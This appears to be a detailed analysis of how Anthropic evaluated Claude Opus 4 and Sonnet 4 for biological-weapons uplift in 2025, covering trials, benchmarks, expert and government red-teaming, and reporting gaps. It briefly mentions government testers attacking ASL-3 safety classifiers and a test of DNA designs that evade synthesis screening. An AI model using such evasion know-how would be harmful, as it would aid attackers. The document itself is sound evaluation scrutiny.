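Anthropic compared both new models with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it had released at ASL-2 three months earlier. In May 2025 it reported Sonnet 3.7's uplift as 1.53×, but it had reported about 2.1× in the earlier system card.

For that earlier trial, Anthropic recruited both outside contractors and its own employees, who worked for 12 hours over two days. The contractors averaged 24% ± 9% without a model and 50% ± 21% with a version of Sonnet 3.7. The employees averaged 27% ± 9% without a model and 57% ± 20% with one. The average score roughly doubled in both groups. Deloitte revised its rubric between the two releases, and the uplift for Sonnet 3.7 fell to 1.53× on the new rubric. Anthropic did not say what Deloitte had changed, or whether the new figure covered contractors, employees or both.

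Rescoring was right for comparing the three models. With Sonnet 3.7's old score, Sonnet 4 would have appeared to help people less than its predecessor had (1.70× against 2.1×), which would be odd for a model that was better at most other things. With the new score, Sonnet 4 was slightly ahead of Sonnet 3.7, and Opus 4 was far ahead of both. For this trial, Anthropic's description of Sonnet 4 as a modest improvement depends on the rescored figure.

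But the revision also shows how much the measured uplift depends on the marking scheme. The new rubric lowered Sonnet 3.7's result by almost 0.6×, and Opus 4 was less than 0.3× below the acceptable limit. Anthropic kept its limits at 2.8× and 5× throughout. If the old rubric had raised the Claude 4 results by the same proportion as Sonnet 3.7's, Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5×, clearly over the acceptable limit, and Sonnet 4 about 2.3×, nearly as close to that limit as Opus 4 was on the new rubric. There is no reason to expect the effect to be exactly proportional for plans of different quality, so these are not estimates of what Deloitte would have found. They do mean that Opus 4's score of 2.53× being below the 2.8× limit is not very significant.

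The old criteria for average scores would also have separated the two models. In the Sonnet 3.7 system card, Anthropic took an average below 50% to suggest that people had got several key steps wrong, and an average of 80% to indicate ASL-3 capability. Sonnet 4's group averaged 42%, below the lower threshold, and Opus 4's group averaged 63%, between the two. Anthropic had chosen those thresholds for the old rubric, however, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

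### The earlier version of Sonnet 4

Anthropic disclosed that the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot, which it thought was "likely less capable" than the released model. This matters more for Sonnet 4 than it would have for Opus 4, because Sonnet 4 was the model for which Anthropic needed to rule out ASL-3 capability. In automated tests, Anthropic counts the best score by any snapshot, which makes the results cautious, but that could not make the human trial more cautious if nobody had tried the stronger snapshots with people.

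To reach the 2.8× limit, users of the final Sonnet 4 would have needed an average of 70%, which is 28 points above the snapshot's result and seven points above that of Opus 4. It seems unlikely that the last part of training made so large a difference in a model that was weaker than Opus 4 overall. But Anthropic had considered Opus 4 too close to the limit even though its uplift was below 2.8×, so the final Sonnet 4 could also have been too close without reaching the limit. A rise of ten points, to 52%, would have put it at 2.1×, halfway between the snapshot's result and that of Opus 4. Anthropic never said where the range it considered too close begins, so the trial does not show whether the final Sonnet 4 would have been in it.

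Anthropic called the results initial and planned more analysis and testing, though it did not expect this work to change its decision. To clear Sonnet 4, Anthropic therefore needed to support the trial with tests it could run on the final model.

### From a plan to a laboratory

All these numbers come from written plans, which a person would have to carry out to cause harm. Biologists disagree about how much a language model can help with that. The dispute is mostly about tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Anthropic's examples were the visual cues that tell an experienced worker when a reaction is ready and the parts of a procedure that nobody writes down. If novices are held back by a lack of this knowledge, a model that improves their plans may not bring them much closer to a weapon.

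Ho and Berg separated out *somatic* tacit knowledge, the physical skill that comes from doing experiments. They agreed with sceptics that a text-based trial like Anthropic's does not test it. But they thought sceptics overstated its importance, since expert virologists do not usually treat it as a much greater obstacle than the others. They also noted that a well-equipped laboratory is needed, and that one is expensive and difficult to set up without attracting attention, though many people already have access to one. They concluded that the tests available in mid-2025 were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in activating ASL-3 because the tests did not rule the possibility out either.

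In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot trial in which eight people carried out fairly basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude. It cautiously concluded that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many had suggested. If novices can manage laboratory work without much practice, a better plan is more useful to an attacker, though the model adds less if they can manage with only the internet. Neither inference is strong, because the trial had only eight people and the tasks were easy.

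*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study by another group, was also too small to produce statistically significant results. It is useful mainly because it distinguishes knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", which includes whether an AI system can pass on practical know-how that usually takes years to acquire. Anthropic's trial of written plans measured only knowledge-based uplift.

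### A randomised trial with 153 novices

In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was co-sponsoring a much larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial funded by the Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. Participants finished their laboratory work in August 2025, two weeks before Anthropic's post. The researchers thanked employees of several AI companies, including Anthropic, for help with the trial's design and operation. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

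Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, much more time than Anthropic's two days. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which materials and equipment to use. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including the AI summaries in search engines. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

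The five tasks together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. Three formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The main question was how many people would complete all three.

Only four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with language models substantially hindering people, substantially helping them, or anything in between. No individual task showed a statistically significant difference among all participants. Growing cells came closest, with 68.8% succeeding with language models and 55.3% without. The difference on that task was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions.

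Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it carries less weight than the main result. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5% probability that the models helped at all. People with language models also got further through the tasks before stopping, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

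The trial's size was less of an advantage than it seems, because far fewer participants finished the core sequence than the researchers had planned for. They had assumed completion rates of 18.8% in the internet-only group and 40.4% in the group with language models. In a companion forecasting study, experts and practised forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both pairs of figures imply that language models would slightly more than double the completion rate. Given the internet-only group's actual rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.0 and a 73% chance of detecting one of 3.0. At such low completion rates, those odds ratios correspond to uplifts of about 1.9× and 2.7×. The trial would therefore probably have detected an uplift just below Anthropic's 2.8× limit, but it had about a one in four chance of missing it.

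The need for hands-on skill does not fully explain which tasks novices found hard. Most novices managed to grow cells even without a language model, as in Anthropic's small pilot, although this task was supposed to depend most on tacit knowledge, because workers usually learn it from a mentor and judge the cells' health by eye. Novices did much worse at assembling DNA, and the models contributed to this by frequently giving people wrong sequences and wrong materials. As a result, people with language models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. These errors come from the limits of a particular generation of models, and a better model could remove them without teaching anyone a manual skill.

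Participants also had trouble getting good answers from the models. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before the trial, but the people who used them most did no better at growing cells, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for one to examine. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with language models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that they would have. Hong and colleagues suggested that a novice may lack the background to notice a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. If so, models' high scores on biology tests written by experts overstate how much the models can help a beginner.

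### What the laboratory trial can tell about Opus 4

Participants in the language-model group could use Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and several OpenAI models from the first day, and could switch among them. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available in the sixth week, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last. Claude models produced 25.7% of the model-generated text, less than Google's or OpenAI's models did. Hong and colleagues did not report how much of that came from Opus 4 and how much from Sonnet 4, so their trial gives no uplift figure for Opus 4 and no comparison between the two Claude models.

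It does bear on the group of leading models that included Opus 4. Anthropic derived its 2.8× limit for real-world uplift, and a laboratory is much closer to the real world than a written plan. The upper end of the range for a typical task, 2.62×, is just below that limit. Someone who thought in May 2025 that Anthropic was being too cautious could reasonably cite this as support.

There are good reasons not to treat this result as proof that Claude Opus 4 fell below the threshold, though. A figure for one task does not carry over directly to a whole project, since small gains at each stage can add up. Hong and colleagues estimated the uplift for completing the core sequence at 1.32×, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35, but that too comes from the analysis they chose after the fact. They gave participants a working laboratory and left out obtaining materials, which may be where an attacker most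 needs advice, or may be an obstacle that no advice can remove. Their volunteers worked four hours a day for eight weeks, whereas Anthropic's imagined attacker has money and up to a year. The researchers warned against using the result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, nine months after the release of Opus 4. At launch, Anthropic had its 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people, in which an older model gave no measurable help, and a trial of written plans, in which Opus 4 raised scores two and a half times. Neither was enough to show that Opus 4 was well below the threshold. The later trial makes a large uplift from the models of mid-2025 look less likely, and the 21-point gap in Anthropic's own trial remains the main evidence from trials with people that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differed.

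## Tests of the models' own biological knowledge and skill

Automated tests are much faster to run than trials with people, and most of these results are for the finished Sonnet 4, which nobody used in the trial of written plans. To draw out the models' abilities, Anthropic generally gave them search tools for knowledge questions and specialised biology software for longer tasks, and it rewrote its prompts after studying where the models failed.

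The tests in the table below concern ASL-3. The model works alone in all of them, so the scores measure what it knows or can do, not how much it would help a beginner.

| Test | What it measures | Level of concern | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology task 1 | Completing a long virology project, from design to laboratory protocols | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | 0.83 | 0.55 | Slightly below Sonnet 4 |
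| Long-form virology task 2 | The same for a different pathogen | As for task 1 | 0.720 | 0.635 | Slightly below Sonnet 4 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving practical problems in virology laboratories, often from images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above it, slightly ahead of Sonnet 3.7 | Above it, behind Sonnet 3.7 | Above it |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Knowledge of specific steps towards a weapon | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 | 18 (17 in its own system card) |
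| DNA-synthesis screening test | Designing DNA that would work and would also get past the safety checks on orders | Doing both for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | General skills in molecular biology | Human level on all four parts | Human level or better on three | Near human level | Behind Sonnet 4 on three parts |

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differed most clearly on the virology tasks and by a smaller margin on LAB-Bench. Opus 4 scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, but both models scored above the level of concern. The knowledge questions and the screening test did not distinguish between them.

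### The virology tasks

Anthropic developed the long-form virology tasks with Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and Signature Science, a scientific services firm. Each task represents the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. The model must do design work on a computer and write laboratory protocols, and it succeeds only if it gets every subtask right. These tasks resemble the long, failure-prone work in Anthropic's threat model more closely than the other automated tests do.

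Anthropic reported a "max of 5" score for the first task and a "pass@5" score for the second, but did not define either term. "Max of 5" usually means the highest score from five runs of a task. "Pass@5" is the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of five, on average, has a pass@5 of about 67%, because the chance of five failures in a row is about 33% (0.8⁵). Both measures give higher figures than a single attempt would. On the second task, Anthropic also used the best performance it had seen from any snapshot, and for a portion that Sonnet 4 had refused to do, it used results from a helpful-only version.

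Anthropic's rule-in evaluations are supposed to require consistent, reliable performance, which one good run in five does not show. Keeping the best of several attempts is therefore less suitable for ruling a capability in than for ruling it out. This may be why Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, even though the model scored 0.83 on the first task, above the 80% rule-in mark. Anthropic wrote only that its higher performance on both tasks "increases our level of concern", and did not say whether a model had to pass both tasks or just one.

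Anthropic published the scores for the two parts of each task three months later, when it released a small update called Opus 4.1. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives Opus 4 scores of 0.98 for sequence design and 0.85 for protocol design on the first task, and 0.91 and 0.79 on the second. Multiplying the two parts gives 0.83 and 0.72, the overall scores reported in May. The later document gives an overall score of 0.84 for the first task, but rounding could explain the difference. Anthropic did not describe how it calculated the overall scores, but the figures for Opus 4.1 fit the same pattern.

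If Anthropic does multiply the parts, a model needs about 0.9 on each to pass the 80% mark. Opus 4's remaining weakness was in the laboratory protocols, and even a perfect design score would have left it just short of passing the second task, at 0.79. Anthropic attributed the improvement across Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 mainly to sequence design. If Sonnet 4 wrote protocols as well as Opus 4 did, its design scores would have been about 0.65 on the first task and 0.80 on the second, well below Opus 4's.

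The design scores are hard to reconcile with the later laboratory trial, in which language models often gave novices the wrong sequences. However, the novices used several models and lacked the prompts and specialised tools that Anthropic gave Opus 4. An attacker would have to set the model up in a similar way to get the performance that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold". That is correct, but both scores were also above 50%, in the middle range where Anthropic's own rule calls for additional evaluation. The virology tasks did not rule out ASL-3 capability in Sonnet 4, so Anthropic had to rely on other evidence to rule it out.

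Sonnet 3.7 had been in the middle zone too. Its system card reported a score of 69.7% on a single virology task with 13 subtasks, using what Anthropic called the most conservative scoring approach. That is higher than either of Sonnet 4's scores, yet Anthropic found in May that Sonnet 4 did slightly better than Sonnet 3.7. The task or the scoring must have changed, as Deloitte's rubric for the written plans did. Anthropic did not explain the change, so the 69.7% cannot be compared with the later figures.

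### Saturated tests

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers problems that virologists encounter in the lab. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes tests of another AI model, 172 of the 279 questions require images. Anthropic used the hardest format, in which a model must choose every correct statement and no incorrect ones. The questions are so difficult that experts averaged only 22.1%, even though SecureBio gave them questions in their own specialities and let them use the internet.

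Anthropic considered the VCT saturated, "since even the Claude Sonnet 3.7 score exceeds the human baseline". Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. The best score they knew of in June 2025 was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3. They considered it implausible that half the questions were faulty, so models still had plenty of room to improve.

The disagreement is over two meanings of "saturated". In one, models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer shows which of them is better. Ho and Berg meant this, and later results support them. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, scored 57.4% on the VCT and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 48.3%, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card.

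Anthropic meant that models had passed the threshold below which a score would be reassuring. It used the word in the same way for a programming test in the Claude 4 system card. Only about a third of Opus 4's attempts succeeded, but that exceeded the 20% threshold, and Anthropic declared the test "no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation". In this sense, the VCT could not help rule out ASL-3 capability for either model in May 2025, although it could still rank them.

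Sonnet 4 did worse than Sonnet 3.7, which was a little surprising. The result fits Anthropic's view that Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly in biology, but a lower score on one test does not show that the model was safe. Both Sonnet models answered these questions better than the average specialist.

Anthropic had also lowered its threshold for concern on the test. For Sonnet 3.7, the threshold was consistent expert-level performance in every branch of virology tested. Anthropic had found that human experts did well only in their own branch, so a model would have needed broader expertise than any of them to reach it. For the Claude 4 models, the threshold was the experts' average, which was more cautious because a model could reach it more easily.

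The format of a test can also make it look saturated. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) report in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI tested its models o1 and o3 on an easier version of the VCT, with one correct answer per question, and both scored 59%. This suggested that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, but in the format that Anthropic used, SecureBio found scores of 35% for o1 and 44% for o3.

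LAB-Bench is a public set of multiple-choice questions from FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for science. Anthropic used the parts on laboratory protocols, DNA sequences, cloning (copying and combining pieces of DNA), and reading figures. Opus 4 reached or exceeded human level on the first three, with scores of 0.68, 0.69 and 0.55, but was well below it on reading figures, with a score of 0.48. Anthropic described Sonnet 4 as "nearing the human baseline".

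Neither model reached Anthropic's level of concern, which required matching people on all four parts of LAB-Bench. But in February 2025, Anthropic had called LAB-Bench saturated for Sonnet 3.7 and written that it no longer considered the test "a valid rule-out evaluation". Three months later, it used the same threshold for two models that did better than Sonnet 3.7 on most of the test, without repeating the warning or explaining why the test was useful again. If LAB-Bench could not rule out concerning capability in the weaker Sonnet 3.7, it seems unlikely that it could do so for Sonnet 4. Anthropic may have included the test only to track progress, which was one of its stated reasons for using it.

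The rule would have been weak even without this history. A model that read scientific charts badly would fall below the level of concern even if it were very useful to an attacker. Anthropic also ran LAB-Bench without search or bioinformatics tools, so the scores probably understate what someone could get from either model with ordinary software.

### Two tests that neither model passed

Deloitte's biosecurity staff wrote the 33 knowledge questions. Experts graded the models' answers by hand and compared them with answers collected in 2024 from people with general science degrees, people with degrees in the relevant field, and specialists with doctorates. A model reached the level of concern if it matched or beat the specialists on 27 questions. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat them on 17, which Anthropic described as "well below the threshold of concern".

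Failing this test is not good evidence that a model is harmless, because an expert-level model would almost always fail it too, at least if ties were rare. A model that knew exactly as much as the specialists, and did better or worse on each question by chance, would beat them on 16 or 17 of the 33 questions. The score of 17 is therefore what one would expect from a model at the level of a specialist with a doctorate, and the threat model concerns people whose training may have stopped at an undergraduate degree. Anthropic also reported only how often the models beat the specialists, whereas its threshold of 27 counts ties as well, so the models may be closer to the threshold than they appear.

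One defence of the high bar is that a weapons project can fail at its weakest step, so a model that is excellent on half the questions and poor on the other half might leave a beginner stuck. But Anthropic did not publish scores for the separate steps, so readers cannot tell whether the models had such gaps.

Anthropic considered the grading unreliable, and it reported Sonnet 3.7's score as 17 in that model's system card but 18 in the one for Claude 4. An identical score for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is therefore weak evidence that they knew the same amount. Four months later, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* no longer listed the questions among Anthropic's biological tests, though it still listed LAB-Bench.

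Companies that make DNA to order check their orders, and SecureBio's screening test, unlike the other tests, covers whether a model can produce a working design that would also get past those checks. SecureBio used ten pathogens. Every model met one requirement or the other, but none met both in the same design. Anthropic had also set a lower threshold, at which it would consider a model close to the level of concern, but it did not say whether any of the models had reached it.

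This test gives the clearest negative result of the ASL-3 tests, and the result is the same for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. But it covers only one obstacle, and a model that failed it could still help an attacker with other parts of a project. This is presumably why the result did not rule out ASL-3 capability for Opus 4.

The detailed scores in the original chart deserve little weight. The chart showed both new models doing worse than older ones on one criterion, which Anthropic attributed to a difference in how newer models approach the biology. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed an error in how the chart showed the scores for that criterion and one other. The correction did not change the finding that no model had completed the whole task.

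### What outsiders can learn from the scores

Ho and Berg compared the public tests that several companies use and found that models had quickly reached or passed expert level on most of them. They considered these high scores ambiguous because benchmarks almost never capture the complications of real projects.

They gave more weight to the VCT than to LAB-Bench. SecureBio wrote the VCT's questions to cover practical know-how that people cannot find online, while LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general. For LAB-Bench's protocol questions, for example, FutureHouse inserted errors into public protocols and asked models to find them. A real attacker could look up the correct version. On this view, the most relevant public test was one on which Sonnet 4 had already outscored the experts. Anthropic, too, has since written that it needs to know more than how well a model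 "performs on a quiz".

The private tests are harder to judge because so little is known about them. Ho and Berg credited Anthropic with publishing more than its competitors. They counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, including the work with people, against four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not given clear levels of concern for individual tests. But they noted that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result brings extra restrictions. They wrote that without more detail, outsiders mostly have to trust what the companies tell them.

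Two months after Ho and Berg's analysis, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposed a standard for such reports. Its 28 criteria cover what a reader needs to interpret a test, such as the number of questions, the exact model version, the prompting, the uncertainty of the score, and human performance. Where details would be dangerous to publish, it recommends that a company show them to an independent body and publish a statement from that body.

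In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they had chosen because they were among the most detailed available. Two of them usually assessed each test separately, all three settled the disagreements, and they invited the companies to object. They found the following for the best-reported test in each document:

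| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | LAB-Bench | 11 of 23 |
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench | 11 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | VCT and a test of hazardous knowledge | 5 of 19 |

Anthropic's reporting was clearest for a public test whose questions and human scores FutureHouse had already published. Reed and colleagues used the 33 knowledge questions as an example of unclear reporting. Readers cannot tell whether these questions require a model to recall facts or to plan, or whether a good answer is a summary or a detailed technical account. A sample question with the sensitive parts removed would have helped.

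All three companies failed to meet the same seven criteria. They did not publish sample questions or fully describe how they prompted the models and what tools they provided. Without that description, readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or the testers' lack of effort. This matters more for Sonnet 4 than for Opus 4, because Anthropic relied on Sonnet 4's lower scores to keep it at ASL-2.

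The companies also did not state what combination of results would have changed their conclusions. Anthropic gave a level of concern for most tests, as Reed and colleagues acknowledged, but did not explain how to combine the results. Sonnet 4 was above the level of concern on the VCT, in the middle zone on both virology tasks, and below the level of concern on the other three tests. A reader could not have determined in advance from Anthropic's publications whether a model with those results belonged under ASL-2 or ASL-3.

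The comparison has limits. The companies wrote their reports before the standard existed, and the comparison's three authors, who had all helped write the standard, accepted that other people might score some criteria differently. The standard also measures only the quality of the reporting. A company could run an excellent test and describe it badly, so the low totals are a reason to be unsure about Anthropic's tests but do not show that the tests were bad.

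### How Anthropic ruled out ASL-4

Anthropic used three other assessments to rule out ASL-4, which concerns help to state weapons programmes, mostly by showing that the new models had not moved far beyond Sonnet 3.7. The first was a set of SecureBio questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08, Sonnet 4 0.37 ± 0.08 and Sonnet 3.7 0.41 ± 0.1. SecureBio expected human experts to score about 10%, so Anthropic treated the lack of a clear increase as weak evidence. Counting only the best of 30 answers to each question raised the scores to 0.81 for Opus 4 and 0.74 for Sonnet 4, but Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which answers were right. (The same objection applies to the best-of-five scores on the virology tasks, where Anthropic chose the more cautious measure.) The second assessment consisted of six computational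 biology tasks developed with Faculty.ai, a British AI company. All three models were clearly below the rule-out bar on four of them. On one of the others, half of the Claude 4 models' outputs exceeded the lower bound, though Anthropic found that models could score very highly on some tasks by looking up published results, an ability it did not want to measure. In the third, a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned several helpful-only snapshots over two days and reported that Opus 4 gave some uplift in at least one place but was about as capable overall as a helpful-only version of Sonnet 3.7. The case for ruling out ASL-4 depends heavily on Sonnet 3.7 having been far from that level, and Anthropic warned that comparing each model with the last can hide a gradual approach to a threshold. It is still stronger than any case Anthropic could make for ruling out ASL-3 for Opus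 4, because the computational tasks and the specialist's report both suggested that the model could not yet do what an expert team would need.

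## What outside experts and government testers contributed

The automated tests had not settled whether Sonnet 4 could stay at ASL-2, but Anthropic also had assessments from outside specialists, who questioned the models directly, and from government institutes, which ran their own tests. Anthropic published short summaries of the specialists' conclusions but none of the government results.

### Deloitte's three days with the models

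Deloitte, which graded the written plans, also did the expert red-teaming. Over three days, staff with extensive biosecurity experience held long conversations with Claude about difficult problems in weapons development. They worked through scenarios to find where an attacker might get stuck and how the model failed. They used both the standard models and helpful-only versions.

Anthropic asked for a detailed written report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm, and did not set a score that would count as dangerous. Anthropic had to answer nearly the same question itself, and no automated test addressed it as directly. A specialist can also weigh a model's strength at one stage of a project against its weakness at another. But "meaningfully" is no more precise than the policy's "significantly", so the answer depends partly on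 which specialist gives it.

Anthropic reported that the specialists noted "substantially increased risk" from Opus 4 in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. Sonnet 4 had improved in some parts, but not enough to increase harm. Deloitte found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Both Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 still made critical errors that would have kept "many actors" from succeeding.

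This finding is only partly reassuring, because errors that stop many attackers do not stop all of them. Anthropic also wrote that Opus 4 still did poorly in other key parts of the process. An attacker who relied on the model at every stage would fail at those parts. But an attacker with other sources of help would need the model only for the steps they could not otherwise complete, so its uneven capability could be enough. Whether it was enough depends on which parts had improved, which Anthropic did not publish.

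Anthropic did not say how many specialists took part, whether they disagreed, or whether they knew which model they were questioning. Specialists who knew they were questioning the company's most powerful model may have been readier to find it alarming. Specialists also know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, which the novices in the later laboratory trial often could not, so their sessions may overstate how much a beginner would get from the model. On the other hand, three days is far less than the year that Anthropic's imagined attacker has. Most of these problems apply to both models, so they weaken the comparison between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 less than the claim that Sonnet 4 would not increase harm.

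The red-teaming is less independent of the other evidence than it seems. Deloitte took part in it, graded the written plans, wrote the 33 knowledge questions and helped develop the virology tasks. Anthropic also named Deloitte and SecureBio among the organisations whose specialists it had consulted on how an attack might happen. The written plans, the virology tasks and the red-teaming separated the two models most clearly. If Deloitte's staff misjudged which steps are hardest for an attacker, the same mistake could have affected all three results.

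### A model unlike earlier ones

More generally, Anthropic wrote in the system card that "several" of its outside red-teaming partners had found that Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently from any model they had previously tested". In its report on the safeguards, Anthropic attributed the same observation to "some" of them. Neither document names these partners or explains what the difference was.

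Deloitte may have been one of them, but "several" implies there were others whose sessions Anthropic did not describe. The only other biological red-teaming in the system card was by the specialist who assessed ASL-4 capability. That specialist saw no overall improvement over Sonnet 3.7, so they were probably not among the partners who noticed a qualitative difference. The two views are compatible because the ASL-4 assessment concerned help for experts who want to develop new weapons, and a model could become much better at guiding people through known methods without becoming better at devising new ones.

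The partners' observation is weak evidence that Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, because they might have meant that it gave better advice about weapons or only that it used tools more skilfully and worked longer without help. The observation is a better reason to doubt that Anthropic could rule the capability out. Much of the case for a new model's safety rests on its resemblance to an older one that people have already used without disaster, and that argument is much weaker if experienced testers think the new model differs in kind from its predecessors. Anthropic reported no similar remark about Sonnet 4, but it did not say whether the same partners had tested that model.

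### What the public knows about the government tests

Two government bodies tested Opus 4 before its release: the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The US institute had made an agreement with Anthropic in 2024. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that the institute's expertise would help "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment".

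Anthropic described the tests of Opus 4 in two short paragraphs. The institutes tested the model jointly but independently assessed its capabilities in CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous action. Anthropic did not report the results, the methods or the length of the tests. It mentioned only Opus 4, so readers do not know whether either institute tested Sonnet 4. This gap is important because Anthropic claimed to have cleared Sonnet 4.

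Anthropic added that the institutes "will also receive" a minimally redacted copy of its capability report. The future tense suggests that they had not received the final report when Anthropic published the system card. If so, they could not have reviewed the company's finished argument before the release. But Anthropic also wrote in the system card that it shares its "complete assessment" with the partners who evaluate its models before deployment. It did not reconcile the two statements or say what kind of material it would redact.

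The institutes also analysed chemical risks, which Anthropic did not test itself. Because the CBRN-3 threshold includes chemical weapons, Anthropic could clear Sonnet 4 only if the model was also well short of giving significant help with those. Anthropic cited only the institutes' analysis as evidence on this point, and did not say which models the analysis covered. If the institutes had found little chemical risk from Opus 4, it would be reasonable to expect even less from Sonnet 4. But Anthropic did not make that argument, and the public cannot tell whether the institutes' findings would support it.

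Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published four months later, gives more detail about the collaboration, mostly about Anthropic's safeguards. It explains that both institutes attacked successive versions of the ASL-3 classifiers, including on Opus 4 before its release. They found a range of weaknesses, which Anthropic used to strengthen the system. These findings concern how well the ASL-3 protections worked and do not settle whether Opus 4 needed them.

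The post does answer one earlier criticism. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about a model from 2024, inferred from Anthropic's silence that the UK institute had received only very limited access to that model. It argued that testers with so little access could miss dangerous abilities that users with more time and better techniques would later find. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that it had given the institutes internal documentation and versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded. It wrote that the helpful-only versions had made "capability benchmarking" possible, so the institutes could measure what the models could do without refusals interfering. Anthropic published none of these measurements.

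On 3 June 2025, twelve days after the launch of Claude 4, the US Commerce Secretary announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) saw this as a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. The institute has since changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks the institute evaluates.

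The institute, renamed CAISI, published results for Opus 4, but on other subjects. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, including Opus 4. Its key findings concern performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption, not weapons. NIST's later evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, includes scores for Opus 4 in cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics.

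Even these scores are a useful check, because they show that results can differ by several points when someone else runs the test. On SWE-bench Verified, the institute measured 66.7% for Opus 4, compared with Anthropic's 72.5%. On GPQA, it measured 78.8%, compared with Anthropic's 74.9% without extended thinking. Differences in how the two organisations ran the tests probably explain the gaps. Readers cannot compare results in this way for the virology tasks.

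### The nuclear agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration assesses radiological and nuclear risks for Anthropic. To protect sensitive nuclear information, it shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company. Anthropic's decision-makers therefore had to take the agency's conclusions about nuclear weapons largely on trust, whereas they could study the full biology results and withhold some of them from the public.

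This division of work is sensible because the agency knows far more about nuclear weapons than an AI company does or should. But Anthropic described the partnership only in general terms, as an evaluation of "our AI models". It did not report a conclusion about Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, or say that the agency had tested either one before release.

### What the institutes published in 2024

The institutes had been much more open about an earlier Claude model. In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a technical report on their joint tests of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before. They described the tools they gave the model, the number of attempts they allowed and how they calculated their margins of error. They also explained how they had first tried the tests on a separate set of tasks and fixed the problems they found. NIST later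 published findings from a second joint evaluation, of OpenAI's o1, which also covered biology.

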